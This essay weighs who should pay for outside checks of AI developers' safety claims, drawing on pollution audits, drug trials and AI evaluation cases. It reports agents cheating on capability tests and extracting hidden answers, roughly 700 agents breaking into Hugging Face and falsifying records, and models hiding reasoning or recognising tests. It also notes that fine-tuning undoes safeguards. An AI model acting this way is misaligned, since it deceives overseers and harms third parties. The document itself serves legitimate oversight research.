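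About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator punished them most often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just over the limit. Critics who say that checks achieve little without consequences can fairly cite this result. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

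### Which change did the work

The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payer, the fee and the supervision together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from changing the payer. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central pool pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, the factory can look for a lenient one. If someone else chooses but the fee is too low, the auditor cannot afford to take the measurements. If the fee is generous but there are no back-checks, the auditor can keep the money and invent the readings anyway, and perhaps take a bribe as well.

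Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that supervision and rewards mattered a good deal. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise that change, so something else may have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at factories under the old system, which were still paying them. Apparently, an auditor can become more honest without a new payer once it learns that somebody may repeat its work.

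The central pool held money the researchers had raised for the study, so it was unusually similar to a donor's grant. But a donor who only pays an AI evaluator copies just one part of the package.

### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has far more studies of paid research, though most compare existing trials rather than running experiments. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion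 (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rate that evidence as low quality. The reviewers had too few papers on harmful side effects to draw a useful conclusion about them.

The reviewers found no difference between company-sponsored studies and others in how well they randomised patients or followed them up. The company-sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning that people did not know who was getting which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. An inspector using a standard checklist of good methods would therefore have missed the bias. An AI evaluation that a developer paid for could pass the same kind of inspection and still mislead.

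One innocent explanation for part of this is that a company may pay for trials mostly when it has good reason to think its drug works. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs for different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

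Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective against the same competitor when its maker was involved in the trial. The gap was 39 per cent for drug pairs that had also been tested without a company's backing, and 83 per cent among industry-funded trials alone, where rival companies can each favour their own drug. AI developers that test each other's models may have a similar incentive to find fault, so a harsh report from a competitor also needs checking.

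Most of the effect came from what companies published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap shrank, and differences in the trials' length, doses and patients explained little of the rest. Companies also chose weaker drugs to compare theirs against, a separate advantage not included in the 49 per cent figure. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide.

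Regulators' files show directly that negative drug trials get buried. The University of Oxford's *New review shows improved transparency in antidepressant drug trials* describes 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The US regulator judged 15 of them negative, and eight of those either went unpublished or were published as if they were positive. The record for older antidepressants was much worse, with only 11 per cent of negative trials reported openly.

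Much of this bias could therefore be removed without changing who pays. If developers had to announce each outside test before it began and could not stop the evaluator from publishing, they would lose the tactic most useful to sponsors in medicine, which is hiding unfavorable results. Developers could still hide results if a donor paid for the test but let them veto the report.

### Where sponsorship made no difference

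The best-known null result comes from trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, compared the fall in LDL ("bad") cholesterol in trials with and without industry sponsors. The average difference was 1.77 milligrams per decilitre, with an interval from −11.12 to 7.66, so the data are consistent with no difference. Naci and colleagues attribute earlier signs of bias to real differences between individual statins and doses.

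Animal studies of statins even found greater efficacy when industry did not sponsor them, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Yet in the same paper, 18 of 19 studies with industry money reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging whether statins are worth their price takes many more assumptions. On that question, every company-sponsored study reached a favourable answer, according to *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*.

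Sponsors can influence measurements as well as judgements. In Gujarat, auditors misreported the concentration of soot in chimneys on a large scale. Readers can rely on a reported number only if somebody can find out whether the checker really measured it.

### Rating agencies, Enron and reputation

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as one would expect if it feared losing customers. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex securities built from bundles of debt. An internal surveillance team judged these securities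 more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. An evaluator that takes developers' money might benefit from similarly separating the staff who win contracts from the staff who write reports.

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is the most frequently mentioned case. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. That fits the theory, but one collapse cannot show how often payment corrupts an audit. Other companies paid their auditors in the same way, and most did not collapse as Enron did. Andersen's consulting fees may also have mattered more than its audit fee.

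American lawmakers responded in 2002 by putting auditors under a supervisory body and limiting what else they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the financial regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but that did not become law. Companies also continued to pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed a third-party auditor's incentives.

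Defenders of company-paid checks usually argue that a checker that passes everything will eventually have nothing to sell, because nobody will believe its reports. There is some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Reputation should also work better in a market with only a few checkers, such as AI evaluation, because each has more future business to lose. But Duflo and colleagues say that even very concentrated American markets failed to produce reliable reports without regulators watching. Reputation also depends on people finding out who was lenient, which might take years when the wrong claim is about a rare catastrophe and not a pollution reading that a surprise visit revealed as false within weeks.

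### What donated money changes and what it leaves

Donated money most clearly removes an evaluator's fear of losing the next contract. If a foundation pays the evaluator's salaries, the developer cannot cut them after a bad report. The developer can still refuse access to its next model, so evaluators still face pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

A donor can unintentionally pass on pressure from a developer. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $2 million a year because the evaluator is one of the few groups allowed to test unreleased models. If a developer ends that access, the foundation may decide that the grant no longer serves its purpose and stop funding it. The evaluator's income then depends on the developer's goodwill, even though the developer pays it nothing. The foundation could avoid this by committing to several years of funding regardless of access, or by funding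 tests of publicly available models.

Companies can also influence results by choosing lenient checkers, even when donors pay. Donors can choose which evaluator to fund, but the developer still decides whom to let in unless a law requires it to give access. If donors fund three groups, the developer can admit only the most lenient. In Gujarat, factories that failed to submit an audit risked closure, yet about 30 per cent of those in the new system submitted none. AI developers mostly face no such penalty.

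Unconscious bias is harder to remove, because the person affected doesn't notice it. Max Bazerman and colleagues argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed. But fees are only one reason an assessor might sympathise with a company. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work for an AI company may own shares in it that they cannot yet sell, and that others may hope to work there later. Having a donor pay for the check doesn't change either of these interests. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person must review each important judgement, though a reviewer with the same shares or hopes would be a poor choice.

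The developer can also still influence what gets tested when someone else pays. An evaluator with a grant can choose its own questions, but the developer may supply a version of the model with stronger safeguards than the one it releases, or allow too little time for the difficult tests. Brundage and colleagues say that these terms are usually set in confidential contracts that regulators and the public rarely see. In drug trials, by contrast, a company could choose a weak competitor to test against, but readers could see which one it had chosen.

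Donated money solves the problem of a company paying its own checker, and perhaps part of the problem of the company choosing that checker. But donors have their own interests, which may not be neutral either.

### How far this carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. If the auditor's and the college's readings differed widely and always in the same direction, the researchers could reasonably blame the auditor. No such limit exists for "meaningful help" with a biological weapon. A second team of AI evaluators might use different prompts, score the answers differently and honestly reach the opposite verdict. This makes back-checks less informative and makes it hard to calculate pay based on accuracy.

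Random assignment would be awkward too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to do much the same job. AI evaluators specialise in different risks, so a lottery between, say, SecureBio and Apollo Research would make little sense. New evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. For complicated work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

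These differences probably make AI evaluation more open to a payer's influence, because vague standards leave more to judgement. But evaluators' motives and concern for their reputations may reduce that influence. Many went into this work because they worry about AI, and their donors and peers would think less of them for a lenient report. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, were competing to sell paperwork for less than honest measurements cost. Given these differences, the 29-point gap is not a reliable forecast for AI.

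Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention as an alternative to companies paying their own auditors, and they note that even a small levy on the industry could pay for many more audits. But they recommend no payment model, which seems right given the present evidence. The Gujarat experiment supports a fund that pays checkers, assigns them and repeats some of their work, but it provides much less evidence about a fund that only pays them.

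Researchers could run a version of the experiment with AI evaluators. The true answer to a safety question is often disputed, so they could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model and record who reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector notices. Some evaluators would work under a contract with the developer and others under a grant, with the same access and time. Because there are so few evaluators, each would have to examine many models under both arrangements before the results meant much. The evaluators would also have to believe that their future work for the developer was at stake, or the experiment would leave out the pressure it was meant to measure.

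## What checks of AI developers' results have found

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on AI comes from individual cases. Replication is worth paying for only if it sometimes changes what people believe or do. In the published cases, outsiders have often led companies to improve their tests or correct their arguments. They have rarely overturned a company's main conclusion, and nobody has shown that any of these checks stopped a release.

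### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models helping to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. They based this on claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

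METR's staff examined this argument between August and October 2025. They read the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests, and sent Anthropic a list of questions. METR's donors in effect paid for the work.

The most useful finding came from a follow-up question about how Anthropic trained its models. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's researchers check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Finding none is weaker evidence if the model was penalised in training for writing suspicious things, because it may have learned to leave them out without behaving any better. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further,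 found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report, having apparently missed the problem rather than hidden it.

METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. But it counted six significant issues in an earlier version of Anthropic's report and three in the final version, some of them new. It thought Opus 4 might be able to hide simple reasoning about bad goals, and might recognise Anthropic's tests and behave better in them. It also rejected some of Anthropic's inferences. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans, but METR thought this was barely evidence.

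The review depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. METR wanted to check the company's written answers against the accounts of employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so by giving consistent false answers.

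### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Once a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They found that even this version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the level of danger the company calls "High".

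Few outsiders could afford to repeat this training, so OpenAI instead asked METR, SecureBio and a researcher, Daniel Kang, to criticise its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model (METR, 2025). OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

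METR made 17 recommendations, several of them about ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests, so a verdict of "below High" depended heavily on ProtocolQA. OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and ran all the models again. It also added training data on faulty laboratory instructions and built a similar test from procedures not available online. The retrained gpt-oss still scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but readers now had better reason to believe the result.

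OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. It says it adopted nine of METR's 17, while METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may concern an urgent request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI lists clarified criteria among the changes it made, but METR considers the request only partly met because OpenAI would not reveal the "internal pre-registered thresholds" it said it had.

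Readers need those thresholds to know what "below High" rules out. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model scored between 63 per cent, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile, and 80 per cent, the score experts reached by consensus. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully described the models' scores as either above or below expert level. It published both figures and lists clearer expert comparisons among the improvements that followed the review.

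Other company reports have been less clear. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) says that developers may claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were, or may give no human comparison at all. It also cites research on ordinary benchmarks that found companies testing several versions of a model to get a better score, or comparing their model with competitors' outdated scores. It warns that safety reports might develop similar problems but does not report finding any there. Chris Painter, a co-author, is METR's president, so this criticism comes partly from the checkers.

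SecureBio also tested gpt-oss directly. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the retrained model generally better on biology tasks than DeepSeek's R1, an open model without that retraining, but less reliable than o3. SecureBio used its own methods, and its results supported OpenAI's comparison with o3, although readers have only OpenAI's summary of them.

### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the models' safety filters relaxed. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged OpenAI's o3 to be aligned as well as Anthropic's models or better. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much too willing to help with misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks.

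OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models kept to their original instructions well when users tried to override them, but were less resistant than o3 to some other attacks. On questions likely to lead models to invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which prevented some false statements but made the models less useful.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its praise of o3 is more convincing than its criticism of GPT-4o. The criticism still deserves some trust, because Bowman and colleagues were open about the weaknesses of their tests. They had built their tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using them in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. The researchers blamed their own set-up for these mistakes but did not think they had much effect on the misuse results. They also tried a different automated tester, which found no advantage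 for o3 over the Claude 4 models, so how well o3 compared with Claude depended partly on which tester was used.

OpenAI had a similar experience. In one scenario, Claude seemed easier to trick than o3 until OpenAI found that its automatic grader had made mistakes. When OpenAI accounted for these mistakes, the two models did about equally well.

The exercise mostly confirmed what the companies already believed. OpenAI said Anthropic's results on o3 matched its own internal results, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified were generally ones its research already prioritized. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the two companies published their findings in late August.

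### One model, several scores

A checker's figure can differ greatly from the developer's without either being dishonest, as METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

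METR (2026) worked out the time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Leaving such attempts out removed the data for several long, informative tasks, so the middle estimate is extremely uncertain. METR considered none of the figures robust. If OpenAI had published the highest figure and METR the lowest, many readers would have accused OpenAI of exaggerating, even though both figures came from the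 same team and the same data.

METR nevertheless judged that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared with it. METR's judgement was therefore not fully independent of OpenAI, because it could be wrong if those scores were wrong.

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a test created by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid Epoch to produce the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced o3. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran the test itself and reported a score of about 10 per cent.

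Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, given the model more computing power, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's figure seems to have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, so if the new set had only added 110 problems and o3 had failed every one, it would still have scored about 16 per cent.

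The public version of o3 was also a different model, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version on another benchmark. Alongside the 25 per cent figure, OpenAI's December results had included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found. The 25 per cent figure was therefore not necessarily false, but it was a poor guide to the performance customers would get.

Epoch published an unflattering figure for OpenAI, which had funded its work. This counts only weakly against the idea that funders get the results they want, because OpenAI had paid for the problems, not for this test, and could hardly have stopped Epoch from using a public model. The funding did more harm to the credibility of OpenAI's own score, because readers had no way to confirm that OpenAI had kept its agreement not to train on the problems.

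GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, depended on the software around the model. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported 62.7 per cent with its standard software, which is not designed for any one company's models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare companies. OpenAI preferred the higher one and said Astra had saturated the test.

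The lower score is more useful for choosing between models, and the higher one for judging how well Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. In a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, the higher score would matter more, because an attacker can use whatever software works best. A developer that published only a standard score for a dangerous ability could therefore understate the danger, even if the score allowed a fair comparison with its rivals.

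To find out whether a gap between a developer's result and a checker's comes from bias, the checker has to use the same model version, problems, software and scoring rule as the developer, or change them one at a time. If gaps remain after this and usually favour whoever paid, they are good evidence of bias. The Gujarat researchers could show such a pattern because they had thousands of comparable readings, but nobody has anything like that for AI.

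### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Early accounts made the break-in look smaller and simpler than it was. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, but roughly 700 were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data.

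OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR charged no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers, so better protection for the answers might not have prevented the attack. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined, which meant the records themselves needed checking.

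On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it mainly blames an internal research model whose actions went against the goals of its assigned tasks. This is compatible with METR's findings. OpenAI also reported that it had known since late May that models were getting out onto the internet during tests. After a second alert on 27 June, staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

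The warning in May fell outside the period that OpenAI had asked the investigators to cover, so the findings that reflected worst on OpenAI's management came from OpenAI itself. The investigators contributed a much better account of what the agents had done. A donor who valued a check only by how much harsher it was than the company's own report would have undervalued this one.

Some of OpenAI's claims remain unchecked. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. METR did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of the investigators' task. An outsider could test the claim about safeguards by running them on the records of the attack.

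Pressure to stay on good terms with developers also affected METR's report. The investigators say the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again "impacted judgment calls" as they edited it, but they stand by their conclusions.

### What the developers did next

Companies have most often responded to these checks by rewriting their reports. Anthropic did so in 2025. After reviews in 2026 of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR expected the company to do so again. A clearer report helps readers judge a model but doesn't make the model safer.

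Checks can also influence how companies build and supervise their models. METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and later welcomed the company's plans to move in that direction. In 2026, outside researchers spent three weeks each trying to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to watch their own agents. METR says the researchers found new weaknesses at both companies. If the companies fixed these weaknesses, the exercises may have done more for safety than any of the reviews.

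An effect on releases is harder to show. OpenAI was delaying Astra when the two Hugging Face reports came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then OpenAI had seen private reports from the outside investigators, so their work may have contributed to the delay. But the attack itself was reason enough to delay, and nobody has separated the two influences.

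Many of these checks came too late to affect a release. Claude Opus 4 was already in use when METR reviewed the sabotage report, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. METR examined gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol before release but did not publicly conclude that either was too dangerous to release. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if an outsider rejected its main safety claim shortly before launch.

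### When the checker agrees

Checkers have agreed with the developer more often than not. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it considered whether the model might be deliberately doing badly in tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of the model's reasoning made this look unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

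Developers often control which checks become public, so these cases are not good evidence that most safety claims are true. In a hypothetical example, outsiders carry out 100 checks, of which 80 support the developer and 20 contradict it. If developers allow publication of 90 per cent of the favourable reports and 30 per cent of the unfavourable ones, readers see 72 favourable reports and 6 unfavourable ones. About 8 per cent of the published checks then contradict the developer, compared with 20 per cent of all checks.

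Checkers can also bias the record against developers, even when they are free to publish everything. For example, 80 out of 100 checks might agree with the developer's results. If checkers write up only 20 per cent of those 80 but 90 per cent of the other 20, readers see 16 favourable reports and 18 unfavourable ones, so more than half of the published checks contradict the developer.

The real record probably contains both kinds of bias. OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. By contrast, the companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve it. The cases here also all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, METR carried out most of the safety reviews, and developers that refuse outside checks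 are absent.

| Claim or question | Checker and payer | Access | What differed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sabotage risk is very low | METR, with no fee | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one interview | Same conclusion, but Anthropic had understated training pressure on the model's reasoning | Anthropic revised the report |
| OpenAI: retrained gpt-oss stays below "High" | METR, with no fee; SecureBio and Daniel Kang, whom OpenAI may have paid | Draft paper, data descriptions and transcripts; SecureBio also tested the model | SecureBio's results supported OpenAI, but METR wanted clearer danger thresholds | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations |
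| How well do the two companies' models behave? | Anthropic and OpenAI, using their own staff | Public models with some filters relaxed | o3 matched or beat Claude in many tests; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse on misuse | Mostly confirmed existing priorities |
| How capable is GPT-5.6 Sol? | METR, with no fee | The model, its written reasoning and answers from OpenAI | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating | METR relied on none of the figures |
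| What happened in the Hugging Face attack? | METR and Redwood, with no fee but about $400,000 of free model use | Six days on site, agents' messages and records | About 700 agents, not one or two, and a different motive | OpenAI drew on the findings in its own report |
| OpenAI: o3 scores about 25% on FrontierMath | Epoch; OpenAI had paid for the problems | The public model | About 10% | Readers learned how the public version performed |
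| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, a nonprofit | The model, run with two kinds of software | 62.7% or 99.9% | ARC Prize published both scores |

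## What can be checked without deep access to a model

A donor can pay for a test like Epoch's of o3 even if the developer objects, but a review like METR's of Anthropic's sabotage report needs the developer's help. Without that help, a donor can fund checks only of safety claims that outsiders can test with public access.

### From the public product to the company's files

Anyone can type questions into a chatbot, or send them in bulk through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of testing only the product on sale. Its safeguards can hide the underlying model's abilities, and usage limits can keep testers from running enough trials.

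Early access lets outsiders test a model while the developer can still fix it or delay its release. The time is often short. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can also switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Testers then see roughly what an attacker would get after defeating the safeguards.

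Reading a model's written reasoning can help a tester tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. The tester can also fine-tune the model to try harder or to stop refusing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

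White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as training data, code and internal test results. Auditors can also interview staff.

| Access | A claim an outsider can test | A claim still out of reach |
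|---|---|---|
| Public interface | "Our product refuses direct requests for weapons advice." | "Our next model will be just as safe." |
| Early access | "The new model is no easier to trick than the old one." | "The model lacks dangerous knowledge, whatever our filters block." |
| Safeguards off | "Even without filters, the model gives a beginner little help." | "The model was doing its best in our tests." |
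| Written reasoning | "The model showed no sign of holding back." | "A criminal could not retrain it to be dangerous." |
| Fine-tuning | "A few harmful examples will not undo its safety training." | "The model does not silently recognise our tests." |
| Weights and activations | "We found no internal sign that it recognised these tests." | "We kept the test questions out of its training data." |
| Training data and records | "The test questions do not appear in the data." | "Managers followed our safety rules before release." |
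| Staff and documents | "The safety team approved the release." | "Nobody has hidden anything from the auditors." |

Developers don't always grant access in this order. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack read thousands of internal records but could not send questions to the main model involved.

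### One failure and 300 clean trials

If a developer claims that its model will never explain how to make a nerve agent, one such explanation disproves the claim. A claimed percentage takes more work to disprove. If the developer claims to block 99 per cent of attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts should expect about three to get through. If the claim were true, seven or more would get through only about 3 per cent of the time, so that result would be a good reason to doubt it.

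Showing that there are no failures is much harder. Suppose the safeguards block all 300 attempts, and each attempt had an independent chance p of getting through. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in 100 such attempts would succeed. Out of a million similar attempts, up to about 10,000 could still get through. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

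The 1 per cent limit may be too low. If the 300 attempts were 30 rewordings of ten questions, and the wording never affected the result, the tester effectively made only ten attempts. The limit would then be about 26 per cent.

The calculation also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose all 300 attempts were in English, while a tenth of real attempts are in languages where the safeguards do not work at all. At least 10 per cent of real attempts would then succeed, even though every attempt in the sample failed. Attackers look for such gaps, so a random sample of ordinary requests is a poor guide to what they will find.

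### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and can easily miss a fault that only an odd phrase triggers. They also cannot test the filters separately from the model. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

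Testers with white-box access can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's answer, and use this to search automatically for prompts that defeat the safeguards. These searches find strings of apparent gibberish that no human would think to try. Internal access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If no program could work out the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence that it doesn't than a thousand even-handed answers.

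Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading activations are imperfect and that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly. They also say that people typing prompts have produced some of the most effective attacks on language models. Three co-authors worked at Apollo Research, whose evaluators would benefit from deeper access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and emphasises that the same methods work on any design and test the system people use. It does not settle when an audit needs more access. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, and claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated.

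Later experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues, with important limits. In a 2025 exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. In their own tests, Goyal and colleagues trained detector programs for three kinds of audit. They varied how much of a model's workings each detector could see, how many queries it could use and how large the detector was.

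Deeper access did little to help detectors estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger detectors helped more, probably because unfair treatment shows in the model's answers. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one query as its response to another. Detectors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Both experiments used small models, far simpler than a chatbot.

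In the third audit, the detectors looked for lies by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average. With a view of one layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Seeing more layers barely improved the scores.

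Those scores are for the kind of lie the detectors were trained on. On other kinds, even detectors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. A new model may lie in ways that nobody has collected examples of, so white-box access could be much less useful than the high scores suggest. A donor can buy more queries and computing power, the main things fairness checks need, but not white-box access to a closed model unless the developer agrees.

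### Models that recognise tests

Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. This is true only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and models have become good at telling the two apart.

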